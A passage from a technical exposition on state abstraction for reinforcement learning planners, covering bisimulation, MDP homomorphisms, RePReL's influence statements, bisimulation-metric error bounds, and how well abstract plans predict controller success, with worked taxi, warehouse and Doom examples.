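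A planner can still build a smaller MDP from groups that aren't a bisimulation, but it has to average over states that differ. Abel gives each detailed state a weight, with the weights in each group adding up to 1. If all four states with the passenger aboard form one group with equal weights, driving has an expected reward of (−1 − 1 − 1 + 19) / 4 = 4 and a 25% chance of completing the delivery. No actual state of the taxi has those values. The values also depend on the weights, which wouldn't matter if the groups formed a bisimulation.

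### Groupings that keep less

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the state abstractions in the literature into five types, from strictest to loosest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes the strictest type as preserving the one-step model, as bisimulation does.

| Type | What the states in a group share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and chances of reaching each group | The exact next state |
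| Q-value under every policy | The value of each action, whatever policy follows | Immediate rewards, and where actions lead |
| Optimal Q-value | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterward | Also the values under worse policies |
| Best action and its value | The best action and what it is worth | Also how costly the other actions are |
| Best action only | The best action | Also what the best action is worth |

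Any abstraction of one type also belongs to every type below it. Abel reports that Li and colleagues proved that the first four types preserve the optimal policy and that the last may not. States in a best-action-only group share a best action, but a planner that solves the averaged MDP may choose a different one.

Preserving values is enough for maximising reward, but it doesn't let an inspector predict behaviour. Suppose that driving from square x always takes the taxi to a passenger worth 10 points. Driving from square y takes it to a passenger worth 20 points half the time and to an empty kerb otherwise. The taxi picks up any passenger on the next step, and the job ends. If the other actions are equally good in both squares, x and y have the same Q-values under every policy, so every type of abstraction except the strictest can group them. The log would then look the same for a taxi that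 always finds a passenger and one that finds nobody half the time. Bisimulation keeps the squares apart because the three outcomes give different rewards.

### Renamed actions and whole options

Bisimulation compares states under the same action, so it misses some symmetries. In a square grid with the goal in the northeast corner, going east from one square may be equivalent to going north from its mirror image. An MDP homomorphism can match these moves because it translates actions as well as states. If f translates states and g_s translates the actions available in s, the reward condition becomes:

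$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

The transition condition changes in the same way. *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* also requires an option with a subgoal to be equally likely to stop in matching states. Otherwise, a fetch option might stop in one state and continue in the matching one. An inspector with a log of translated actions needs g_s to find out which way the taxi went.

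Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, extend the idea to semi-Markov decision processes, the kind of model that planning with options requires. If the options keep their names, the conditions for two states in one group are:

$$R(s_1,o) = R(s_2,o)$$

$$\sum_{s' \in G} \Pr(s',N \mid s_1,o) = \sum_{s' \in G} \Pr(s',N \mid s_2,o)$$

They must hold for every option o, end group G and duration N.

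In the five-state example, a "deliver" option would drive until the passenger is delivered. It always succeeds. Without discounting, it takes three steps and earns 17 points from far, two steps and 18 points from north or west, and one step and 19 points from near. If the planner groups all four states as "passenger aboard", its prediction of a delivery is exactly right, but no single prediction of reward or duration is right for all four.

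### How RePReL decides what a controller may ignore

RePReL uses bisimulation to simplify the state for each controller. Its planner, SHOP, breaks a goal into smaller tasks using rules called methods. In the taxi example, one method adds a pickup for a passenger who hasn't reached her destination, and another adds a drop. With two passengers, the plan is pickup p1, drop p1, pickup p2, drop p2.

Each operator o then gets its own MDP, with the same states and actions as the original and the following reward:

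$$R_o(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} R(s,a,s') + t_R & \text{if the subgoal becomes true in } s' \\ 0 & \text{if it was already true in } s \\ R(s,a,s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bonus t_R is a pseudo-reward for reaching the subgoal. Once the subgoal is true, it stays true in this MDP, and the agent receives no more reward.

To decide which facts each controller needs, Kokel and colleagues write influence statements, which they call D-FOCI statements. This one is for fetching a passenger P:

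$$\text{pickup}(P): \{\text{taxi-at}(L_1),\ \text{at}(P,L),\ \text{in-taxi}(P)\} \xrightarrow{+1} \text{in-taxi}(P)$$

It says that while pickup(P) is running, only three facts directly affect whether P will be aboard at the next step: where the taxi is, where P is waiting and whether she is already aboard. The +1 marks an influence on the next time step. The full set for pickup has four statements:

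| Applies during | These things | Directly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Any operator | Taxi's location, chosen move | Taxi's next location |
| Any operator | Taxi's location, chosen move | Ordinary reward |
| pickup(P) | Taxi's location, where P waits, whether P is aboard | Whether P is aboard next |
| pickup(P) | Whether P is aboard | Subgoal bonus |

The method finds which facts matter for pickup(p1) by working backward from the rewards. The ordinary reward depends on the taxi's location, and the bonus depends on whether p1 is aboard. Whether p1 is aboard depends on where she is waiting, so the method adds that fact too. Another pass adds nothing new, so the controller needs only these three facts.

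On a 5-by-5 grid with three passengers and at most one aboard, there are about 179,000 full states (25 squares × 112 arrangements of passengers × 64 sets of destinations). With the abstraction, the pickup controller has to distinguish only 125 (25 squares × 5 positions for one passenger).

RePReL also replaces p1 with a generic passenger, so the same controller fetches every passenger. An inspector who has tested the controller on p1 can expect it to make the same choices for p2 if p2 waits in the same place and the taxi starts from the same square.

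Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL*, a short follow-up, explain why the remaining facts are safe to ignore. They use a condition from Dietterich, which splits the state into relevant facts x and irrelevant facts y:

$$P(x',y' \mid x,y,a) = P(x' \mid x,a)\,P(y' \mid x,y,a)$$

The reward must also depend only on the relevant facts and the action. Summing the probabilities over y′ leaves P(x′ | x,a), which doesn't depend on y. Two states with the same relevant facts therefore meet both bisimulation conditions.

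### What the guarantee rests on

RePReL proves that if the MDP satisfies the influence statements at a fixed depth, the simplified state has the same optimal values as the full one. Li and colleagues had already shown that Q-learning finds an optimal policy with this type of abstraction. So each controller can learn the best way to carry out its operator, provided the influence statements are true.

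People write the statements by hand, and the learning algorithm never checks them. The taxi statements seem to contain a mistake. Only one passenger can hire the taxi at a time, and Kokel and colleagues say that the pickup controller needs information about whether the taxi is free. But the printed statements for pickup(P) don't mention any other passenger. If p2 is aboard, the controller gets the same state as when the taxi is empty, even though p1 can't get in, which violates the transition condition. The plan avoids the problem by delivering each passenger before fetching the next. The guarantee for pickup therefore depends partly on the order in which the planner calls the controllers, and the printed preconditions for pickup don't enforce that order.

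The search for relevant facts also stops after two levels of influence and one time step, to keep the simplified state small. This is enough in the taxi world, because the search runs out of new facts before reaching those limits. But suppose the road had a gate controlled by a light that runs on a timer. A search that stopped at the gate would include the taxi's location, which affects the reward, and the gate, which affects the taxi's next location, but it would leave out the light and the timer. The controller would then receive the same state whether the gate was about to open or had just closed.

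Something similar seems to happen in Box World, one of the four test domains, where a player collects keys and opens locks. The controller for collecting a key gets the player's position, what is next to the player, which of eight directions the key is in and whether the player has it, but not the distance to the key. A key three squares to the northeast therefore looks the same as one six squares away. The farther key takes longer to reach, so the two states have different optimal values and the theorem doesn't appear to apply.

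### What the experiments found

Kokel and colleagues compared RePReL with the version of Illanes and colleagues' system that follows a plan in a fixed order. In the first three domains, they also compared it with a hierarchical learner based on options. The controllers were tables of Q-values, not neural networks. The results combine five runs.

| Domain | Tasks | Controllers: RePReL / Illanes and colleagues | Result for RePReL |
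|---|---|---|---|
| Craft World | Gather wood and iron; make a stick; make an axe; mine a gem | 2 / 8 | Learned faster on all four tasks, with 50,000 steps for each |
| Office World | Deliver mail; deliver coffee; deliver both; visit four places | 2 / 7 | Found the best policy within 15,000 steps on every task |
| Extended taxi | Deliver one, two or three passengers | 2 / 4 | Learned faster on all three; controllers trained on one passenger handled two and three with no more training |
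| Box World | Reach a gem behind one lock; find the key first; open two locks in sequence | 2 / 2 | Learned faster on all three, with 1.5 million steps for each |

RePReL managed this while updating only the active controller at each step, whereas the system it was up against updated all of its controllers.

In the first three domains, RePReL had both a simpler state and fewer controllers, each of which could learn from every object of its type, so the results there don't separate the two advantages. In Box World, both systems had two controllers, so the number of controllers can't explain RePReL's lead. But the conditions for exact abstraction seem to fail in Box World. A simplified state can evidently speed up learning without being a bisimulation, so an inspector shouldn't take fast learning as evidence that the influence statements are true.

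### Each operator optimal, but not the whole plan

Kokel and colleagues claim optimality only for the controllers that carry out each operator. They say they can't guarantee it for the overall policy.

A taxi can drive much farther than necessary even when it takes the shortest route to every pickup and drop-off, as in a recursively optimal MAXQ policy. Suppose the taxi starts at square 0 on a straight road. Passenger p1 is waiting at square 6 and wants to go to 10, while p2 is waiting at 1 and wants to go to 5. If the plan puts p1 first, the taxi drives 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 23 squares. Serving p2 first takes 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10.

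### What the controller ignores and what the planner ignores

RePReL uses two abstractions. The first removes information that a controller doesn't need for its subtask. For example, the pickup controller's input includes the taxi's square but not the passenger's destination. The second removes details that the planner doesn't need between subtasks, so the planner's state includes the destination but leaves the taxi's exact square to the controllers. RePReL's theorem covers only the first abstraction.

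A controller can be right to ignore something that the rest of the plan depends on. Suppose the office robot has two equally short routes to the coffee machine, and one goes through mud. Muddy wheels don't slow the robot down or affect its reward for getting coffee, so the get-coffee controller can ignore them. But the receptionist won't let a robot with muddy wheels into the office. The symbolic state after get-coffee is have-coffee on either route, so the planner predicts a successful delivery even when the robot went through the mud and the delivery will fail. Giving the delivery controller information about the mud doesn't help if the robot has no way to clean its wheels.

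Dietterich's condition stops irrelevant facts from affecting the relevant ones, but the factor P(y′ | x,y,a) lets the controller's actions change the irrelevant facts. For example, mud on the wheels is irrelevant to getting coffee, even though getting coffee can put it there.

The planner's predictions are exact only if its symbols meet the semi-Markov conditions given earlier. Any two states with the same symbols must have the same expected reward, end symbols and duration for every option the planner might call. RePReL doesn't check this condition, and its theorem doesn't imply it.

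An inspector could determine before training whether a controller may ignore the mud, because that depends on the environment and the subgoal's reward. But whether the planner may ignore it depends on the route the trained controller takes. If more training moves the get-coffee controller from the dry route to the muddy one, the planner's predictions become wrong even though its operators haven't changed. The inspector would therefore have to check the operators again whenever someone retrains a controller.

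*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* extends RePReL to several taxis and uses neural controllers. An expert still writes the influence statements, and people still work out the relevant facts by hand. In the taxi tasks, the system learned to deliver up to four passengers, while the comparison methods had success rates near zero after 3 million steps. One of those methods gave each taxi the full state plus a numerical encoding of its plan, so access to the plan wasn't enough by itself.

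With several taxis, the planner also has to decide which one fetches each passenger. The best choice depends on where all the taxis are, so the planner needs every taxi's position even if the controller for a single pickup doesn't. In a worked example, the pickup controller ignores the other taxis. But a collision carries a 100-point penalty and ends the episode, and the controllers in the experiments received every taxi's position. An inspector who relied on the worked example would wrongly conclude that a taxi can't react to the others.

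## How large the error can be when the match is only approximate

In the five-state taxi example, a little ice at west was enough to break exact bisimulation. A real robot's wheels never grip two patches of floor equally well, so the exact method would put almost every state in its own group and barely simplify the model.

Grouping states whose probabilities differ by at most 1% can put states that differ by much more in the same group. Consider a row of 51 squares with slip probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. Each square belongs with its neighbours, so the first and last end up in one group, although the taxi never slips on the first and slips half the time on the last. Researchers therefore measure how far apart two states are and work out how large an error in value that distance can cause.

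### Distances between states

A bisimulation metric assigns a distance to every pair of states, and the distance is zero only when the two are bisimilar. Desharnais and colleagues introduced such metrics in 2004 for random processes with continuous states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, use a version for a fixed policy π:

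$$d(s_1,s_2) = (1-\gamma)\,\big|R_\pi(s_1)-R_\pi(s_2)\big| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s_1),\,P_\pi(\cdot \mid s_2)\big)$$

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and the second uses the Wasserstein distance W_d to compare where the two states lead. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, W_d is the least average distance the sand in one pile must move to form the other. The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, but only one set of distances satisfies it.

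Suppose the taxi always drives and γ = 0.9. From north it always reaches near, while from west, which is icy, it reaches near 99% of the time and stays in west 1% of the time. The rewards are equal, so the distance between north and west comes entirely from moving 1% of the probability from near to west. Near and west are 3.71 apart, so the distance between north and west is 0.9 × 0.01 × 3.71 ≈ 0.033.

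Ferns, Panangaden and Precup showed in 2005 that the values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ), which is 0.33 points here. The actual values are 16.10 and 16.07, so the real difference is less than a tenth of the bound. Most of the excess comes from timing. The taxi earns 19 points immediately from near and usually one step later from west. This delay hardly changes the total, but the metric counts a mismatch at both steps. That makes the bound looser than necessary for someone who only wants the total, but the metric suits an inspector who wants to predict what the taxi does next.

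A second version of the metric ignores rewards and uses labels, the symbols true in each state. The distance between two states is 1 if their labels differ and γ times the Wasserstein term otherwise. This distance limits how much two states can differ in the discounted probability of any event that a certain formal logic can express, such as delivering the passenger without ever entering a closed road.

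### Why small errors grow

For large state spaces, nobody can compute these distances directly. It is easier to measure how wrong the planner's model is about a single step and work out how far the error can spread. Let φ(s) be the abstract state for s, and let R̄ and P̄ be the model's rewards and transition probabilities. The policy chooses actions from the abstract state alone, so it can run both in the environment and in the model. The two errors are:

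$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|$$

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}\; D\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

Both losses are averages over the states and actions that the policy produces in the real environment in the long run. L_P is the transition loss, φP is the true distribution over the next abstract state, and D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the model predicts that a pickup always succeeds but it succeeds 99% of the time, D is 0.01.

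Now let Δ be the average gap between a state's real value and the value the model gives it. A value is the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state, so the gap has three sources. The wrong reward contributes at most L_R. The wrong next-state distribution contributes at most γKL_P, where K is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model. The third source is the gap that already exists at the next state. In the long run, the state after a typical step is itself a typical state, so this adds γΔ:

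$$\Delta \le L_R + \gamma K L_P + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the third source. The model can repeat the same small mistake at every later step, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ).

In many tasks, the agent must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The value is then a discounted probability of success, where a run that succeeds after n steps counts as γⁿ and a run that fails counts as 0. All values lie between 0 and 1, so K is at most 1. The bound no longer includes the reward error and becomes γL_P/(1 − γ), which also limits the average label-based distance between a state and its abstract state.

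| Discount γ | Bound if the loss is 0.01 | Loss needed for a bound of 0.05 | Value of succeeding after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0056 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.00005 | 0.95 |

Even a transition loss of 0.01 gives an error bound of 0.99 when γ = 0.99. Since the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1, this rules out almost nothing. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the bound to 0.09, but a delivery after 50 steps then has a value of only 0.005, so the possible error is eighteen times the value. The bound is tighter because the lower discount factor limits the guarantee to roughly the next ten steps.

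The same argument works with the largest error at any state in place of the average. The bound can be almost exact. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step while it stays in its lane, and the model predicts that it always will. The car actually leaves the lane once in 10,000 steps on average and earns nothing afterward. With γ = 0.99, the model gives a value of 100, while the true value is 99.02. The error is therefore 0.98, just under the bound of 0.99. If the car leaves once in 100 steps instead, the true value drops to about 50. Without more information about the task, an inspector can't expect a much better formula.

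### From DeepMDP to discrete models

In 2019, Gelada and colleagues introduced DeepMDP, which trains a neural network to learn φ and a simpler MDP, called a latent model, by minimizing L_R and L_P. They bounded the error in value both for losses taken over all states and for losses averaged over the states that a policy visits. Their bound on the bisimulation distance applies only to losses over all states, which are often impossible to measure. To train the networks, they also assumed deterministic transitions.

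Delgrange and colleagues removed both restrictions by proving bisimulation bounds for the states that a policy visits and by allowing random outcomes. They also made the latent states discrete, so standard verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can compute the model's values exactly.

The method starts with an already trained policy and records it running in the environment. A variational autoencoder then learns from the recordings, using one network to compress each input into a short code and another to reconstruct the input from that code. Each code is a string of bits that represents one latent state. Training also produces the probabilities of moving from one code to another, the rewards, and a copy of the policy that works from the codes. The guarantees apply to the copy, so an inspector who verifies it has not verified the original network, which the owner might deploy instead.

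Some of the bits hold the labels, so a latent state always has the same labels as the detailed states it stands for. Without this constraint, a model with a single latent state would have a transition loss of zero, because it would correctly predict that the system stays in that state forever. The loss is informative only if the model has to keep the target and the unsafe states apart from the rest.

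Something close to this happened in one of their experiments, which involved balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the autoencoder learned from uniformly chosen recordings, it ended up using only two latent states. Choosing more recordings from rarely used latent states prevented the collapse.

The training procedure also replaces the Wasserstein term with a measure that is easier to optimise. Good training results therefore don't guarantee a small transition loss, as Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge, so the loss has to be measured after training.

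### Measuring the loss from a run

The measurement itself is simple. After each step, look up the probability that the model had given to the latent state that actually came next. Average these probabilities over T steps and subtract the result from 1:

$$\hat L_P = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t),a_t\big)$$

If the model gave every actual outcome a probability of 1, the estimate is 0. But when outcomes are random, the estimate can be high even for a perfect model. For example, driving from the far state leads to north or west with equal probability. If the labels distinguish the two squares, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the estimate for this step is 0.5 although the true loss is 0.

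Each step shows only one outcome, so to compare the two distributions directly, the tester would have to return to the same detailed state and try the same action many times. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the samples instead estimate an upper bound on the loss. A high estimate may therefore come from a bad model or from an unpredictable environment, and an inspector can't tell which from the number alone.

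They also work out how many samples are enough for a "probably approximately correct" bound, which holds to within a margin ε except with a small probability δ. For the loss, this number is −ln(δ)/(2ε²), or about 15,000 steps for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, whatever the discount.

Estimating the bound on value takes far more samples, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) multiplies the uncertainty in the loss as well as the loss itself. To know the value bound to within 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the tester needs to know the loss to within about 0.0001. The number of samples rises with the square of the precision, so this takes about 150 million steps. At γ = 0.9 it takes about 1.2 million. These counts assume independent samples from the policy's long-run behaviour. Consecutive steps of one drive are similar, so a tester who records whole trips would need more.

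### Averages and rare states

The loss is an average over the states this policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. If the model is completely wrong in a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps, the error adds only 0.0001 to the loss, even if that state is the edge of a loading dock. To allow for this, the bound for an individual state is the average bound divided by that state's share of the steps. With γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.01, the average bound is 0.09, but the bound for a state that makes up one step in a thousand is 90.

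Start states suffer from the same problem. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the system runs in episodes and passes through a reset state between them. If an episode lasts 100 steps on average, the reset state makes up 1% of all steps, and the bound on the value at the start is:

$$\big|V_{\text{start}}-\bar V_{\text{start}}\big| \le \frac{L_P}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where ξ_reset is that 1%. With a loss of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives 100. Estimating the bound to within 0.01 from samples would take more than 7 trillion steps by their formula.

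A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when the task has to finish within the episode. Suppose the environment and the model run side by side from the start, with their random outcomes matched so that the probability of disagreeing at each step equals the total variation distance at that step. The probability that they ever disagree during the episode is then at most the loss multiplied by the average number of steps, or L_P/ξ_reset. If they never disagree, they succeed or fail at the same step, so the error is also at most L_P/ξ_reset, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). In the example this lowers the bound from 100 to 1, and a loss of 0.001 would give a useful bound of 0.1. The inspector still needs a model that is wrong much less than once per episode.

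All of these bounds assume that φ identifies target states and unsafe states perfectly, which in practice means assuming that the labelling function is correct. If has-key becomes true when the explorer only brushes past the key, the environment and the model will both count the near miss as a success. The measured loss can then be tiny and the bound correct, even though the task being measured is not the intended one. The bounds also apply to one policy in one environment, so any further training requires measuring the loss again.

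### A planner over rooms

Delgrange and colleagues use these bounds to build a complete plan layer. Their running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, among forklifts and workers. An engineer can easily draw a map of the rooms but can't write down how everything in them moves, so the method takes the map as given and needs only a simulator for each room.

For each room and each exit, the system trains a controller to leave by that exit without entering an unsafe state. The training procedure, WAE-DQN, alternates between improving the latent model and a deep Q-network that picks actions from the latent state. Because the controller's only input is the latent state, it doesn't have to be copied from an original network, which removes the risk of verifying the wrong network.

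The planner then works in a much smaller model. Its states are the ways of entering a room, because the best exit can depend on where the robot came in, plus one state for failure. An operator consists of choosing an exit d. Its probability of success is the average value of the controller for d over the latent states in which the robot is likely to enter:

$$\bar P(\text{leave by } d \mid \text{room, entrance}) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar s \sim \text{entrance}}\big[\bar V^{\pi_d}(\bar s)\big]$$

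All other outcomes count as failure. A standard algorithm finds the exits that maximise the value of reaching the goal room. If nine rooms form a three-by-three grid with a door between each neighbouring pair, there are 12 doors and 24 ways of entering a room, so the planner's model has about 25 states however complicated the rooms are.

These "probabilities" combine the chance of success with the discount for delay, as an option's arrival weight does. If the robot never fails and crosses two rooms in three steps each, the planner uses 0.99³ ≈ 0.970 for each room. The product of the two numbers is 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941, which is the correct value of a six-step trip.

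The plan is readable because it is a list of rooms and exits. The latent states are bit strings in which only the label bits have names. So the inspector gets a measured link between the plan and the controllers' behaviour, but no description of what happens inside a room.

Their main theorem extends the bound to the whole trip:

$$\big|V_{\text{start}}-\bar V_{\text{start}}\big| \le \frac{L_{\text{entry}}+K\cdot \mathbb{E}[L_P]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

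L_entry is the average total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of latent states on entering a room. K is now a different constant, which accounts for each controller having trained alone, from starting states that may occur more or less often under the plan than in training. The theorem also requires training to have covered the states that arise under the plan.

The published version proves only that such a K exists. An earlier version gives a formula for the case where training and plan start from the same set of states. The formula takes the largest ratio between the two probabilities of starting in any state, raises it to the power of the number of states, and divides the result by a fraction. With 100 states and a ratio of only 1.1, the power alone is about 14,000, and the division makes K larger still. The theorem establishes that the error disappears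 as the losses go to zero, but it doesn't give an inspector a usable number for a model with ordinary losses. In the earlier version, Delgrange and colleagues list refining the bounds as future work.

A rival method from 2023 produces controllers with a mathematical certificate of reaching the exit safely. It avoids the problem of an inaccurate learned model, but it requires knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

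### Predictions and results in two games

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom. The grid had nine rooms of 20 by 20 cells and 11 adversaries, some of which chased the agent while others followed the walls or moved at random. The Doom map had eight rooms, with enemies that pursued and attacked the agent. The Doom controllers worked from a single frame plus the agent's speed, angle and health.

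Each game used the same four controllers, one per direction, in all its rooms. Separate training would have required 36 controllers for the grid. A single deep Q-network trained on the whole grid learned to avoid adversaries somewhat but struggled to reach the goal, even though it had three lives in training and the room controllers had one.

The measured losses, with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence for each, were:

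| Exit | Grid world | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Left | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Up | 0.496 | 0.379 |
| Down | 0.481 | 0.481 |

With γ = 0.99, these losses put the bound on the average error in value between 32 and 77. Since the values lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative. Even the simpler bound, loss times episode length, exceeds 1 after four steps. Some of the loss may only reflect the adversaries' random movements, but the bound includes that part too.

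The last step is to compare the predicted and observed values directly. The table shows averages over 30 runs. The success rate is undiscounted, so the prediction should match the last column.

| World | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
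| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

Each Doom prediction falls within the reported margin of the observed value, even after the number of enemies rises from 8 to 20 with the same controllers and latent models. But an inspector who mistook the predicted value for a success rate would be badly misled, since a value of 0.242 corresponds to success in 89% of runs.

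Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid predictions consistent with the results because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. That is a generous test in the second row, where the observed value is 0.010 and the success rate is 0.70. The prediction there is 0.434, more than forty times the observed value, and much of the error seems to concern time. The observed figures imply that successful trips took over 400 steps on average. The prediction corresponds to about 83 steps if every trip succeeds, and fewer if some fail. The plan may well have listed the right rooms in the right order while the model's estimate of how long the agent would spend in them was badly wrong.

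They point out that Doom had both the lower losses and the better predictions, as the theory would suggest. Two environments are weak evidence for this, particularly since the losses for the downward exit are the same. The losses also come from the original training setups, so they don't directly apply to the grids with 25 or 49 rooms and many more adversaries. In both games, adversaries also move between rooms, whereas the theory assumes that the situation in a new room depends only on the door the agent enters through.

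For a plan layer, counting errors per operator may be more practical than counting them per step. A trip through five rooms might take 200 steps, but it involves only five success probabilities that the planner can get wrong. If each is within 0.02 of the truth, the predicted success rate for the whole trip is within 0.1, ignoring the discount. About 6,600 test crossings of each room would establish the 0.02 bound for all five together with 95% confidence, without any latent model. But the tester would have to draw the starting states for each room's crossings from the same distribution as when the plan starts that controller.

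## When the plan mispredicts where a controller ends up

Test crossings that start from the wrong places can give a very precise success rate that is wrong for the plan. This mistake is easy to make because one symbol often covers detailed states in which the next controller does much better or much worse.

Suppose a delivery robot has an operator for going from a corridor into a laboratory through a narrow door. When the robot comes from the office, it stops in state A, facing the door, and gets through 95% of the time. When it comes from the storeroom, it stops in state B, at an angle beside a cupboard, and gets through only 40% of the time. The operator's precondition, in-corridor, is true in both states.

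In the log, 90% of arrivals came from the office, so the operator's success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5%. Then someone edits the plan so that the robot usually visits the storeroom first, and only 20% of arrivals come from the office.

| Plan | Arrivals in A | Success rate at the door | Five such steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 90% | 89.5% | 57% |
| Edited | 20% | 51% | 3% |

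The last column assumes that the five steps are independent. A planner that relies on the log predicts 57% for both plans, because nobody has changed the operator or the controller.

Logging more trips under the old plan would not correct the estimate. After 10,000 trips, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be 38.5 points too high for the edited plan. A success rate therefore describes an operator under a particular entry distribution, and an inspector should read 89.5% as "89.5% when nine arrivals in ten come from the office". The figure would apply to other plans only if the robot always reached the corridor in the same mixture of states, as it would after an option with the subgoal property.

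### Why the previous room matters

The symbols in the corridor example don't contain enough information to serve as the states of an MDP. The current symbol and the operator are the same on every trip, but the operator has a 95% chance of success after the office and 40% after the storeroom, so no single probability can be right for both. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, trace this problem to the entry states, which are the detailed states through which an agent can enter a group from a neighbouring one.

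Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the entry state also changes what the planner should do. A robot in a middle room has to reach the room to the south without touching one unsafe spot. The exit it should take depends on the door it came in by:

| Enters from | Should leave by |
|---|---|
| North | West |
| West | East |
| East | South |

If the robot can turn around in the side rooms, a trip from the north goes through the middle room to the west, back to the middle, east, back to the middle, and then south. A planner with one fixed exit for the middle room can't produce this trip. If it always chooses south, a robot from the north can hit the unsafe spot, and if it always chooses west, the robot goes back and forth between two rooms. An inspector who sees the middle room three times in the log might suspect a planner fault even though the route is correct.

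Delgrange and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of controllers in their model, some planner that chooses each exit using only the current and previous rooms does as well as any planner with a longer memory. This holds because the door fixes the entry distribution, so earlier events can't otherwise affect the rest of the trip. Their grid experiments don't quite fit the model, because the agent carries its remaining lives from room to room and the last door doesn't determine how many it has left.

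The planner also needs the entry distribution for each door. In the grid experiments, Delgrange and colleagues estimated it by running the controllers in random order. But some adversaries chase the agent, so their positions may differ when the agent follows a plan. Separately trained controllers face a similar shift in their starting states. The effect can build up because the agent enters each room repeatedly. Delgrange and colleagues say that, in the worst case, the transition loss measured in training may be unrelated to the loss under the plan.

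### Abstract plans with no detailed version

Researchers in classical planning faced a related problem before anyone put a planner above neural networks. Some planners first solve a simplified version of a task and then fill in the details. A hierarchy of this kind, from abstract to detailed, has the downward refinement property if the planner can always fill in the details of an abstract plan without changing the plan itself. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely used planner, credits Bacchus and Yang with the property and adds that it can rarely be guaranteed in real domains.

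The property can fail even when every step is possible on its own. Suppose a taxi has fuel for 12 moves and nowhere to refuel, and each of two deliveries takes 8 moves. The taxi can make either delivery on a full tank. A planner without a symbol for fuel will schedule one after the other, and no sequence of moves can carry out that plan.

Bacchus and Yang also analysed hierarchies in which an abstract plan has a detailed version with probability below 1. They then built HIGHPOINT, a program that looks for a hierarchy in which this probability is high. The designer of a plan layer could likewise prefer symbols whose plans the robot usually completes.

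Even a plan layer with the downward refinement property could fail. The property means that some sequence of detailed actions carries out the plan. A classical planner searches for that sequence, but a trained controller runs the policy it has learned. In the earlier example of the office robot with muddy wheels, the robot could carry out the plan by fetching the coffee along the dry route. If the controller has learned to take the muddy route, the delivery fails.

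### Retrained controllers and shared causes

Retraining one controller can make a different one fail. Suppose an engineer retrains the controller that brings the robot into the corridor. The new version cuts a corner to save time and reaches the corridor on 99% of trips instead of 97%. But it now stops in A on only 20% of arrivals, so the success rate at the laboratory door drops from 89.5% to 51%. The chance of completing both steps falls from 87% to 50%. The log shows a higher success rate for the retrained controller and a much lower one for the untouched controller, so an inspector relying on success rates would probably look for the fault in the untouched one.

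The figures for five steps also assume that the result of one step has no bearing on the next. In practice several steps can fail for the same reason. Suppose the floor is dry on 90% of days and wet on the rest, and every step succeeds 95% of the time on a dry floor and 40% on a wet one. Over all days each step still has a rate of 89.5%, but the combined probabilities change:

| Event | If steps were independent | With one floor for the whole day |
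|---|---|---|
| Five steps all succeed | 57% | 70% |
| Three attempts at one step all fail | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Multiplying the rates makes a long plan look worse than it is and retrying look much safer than it is, because failures bunch together on wet days. The second error matters more for a system that replans after a failure, since the new plan often sends the robot back to the same door on the same wet floor.

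Multiplication does give the plan's exact success rate, however the steps affect each other, if the inspector measures each step only on trips of the same plan that completed all the earlier steps. In the wet-floor example, the rate would rise from 89.5% at the first step to 92.5% at the second, because a trip that has passed one step is more likely to be on a dry floor. But a newly edited plan doesn't have any trips to measure yet.

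### Splitting symbols and adding memory

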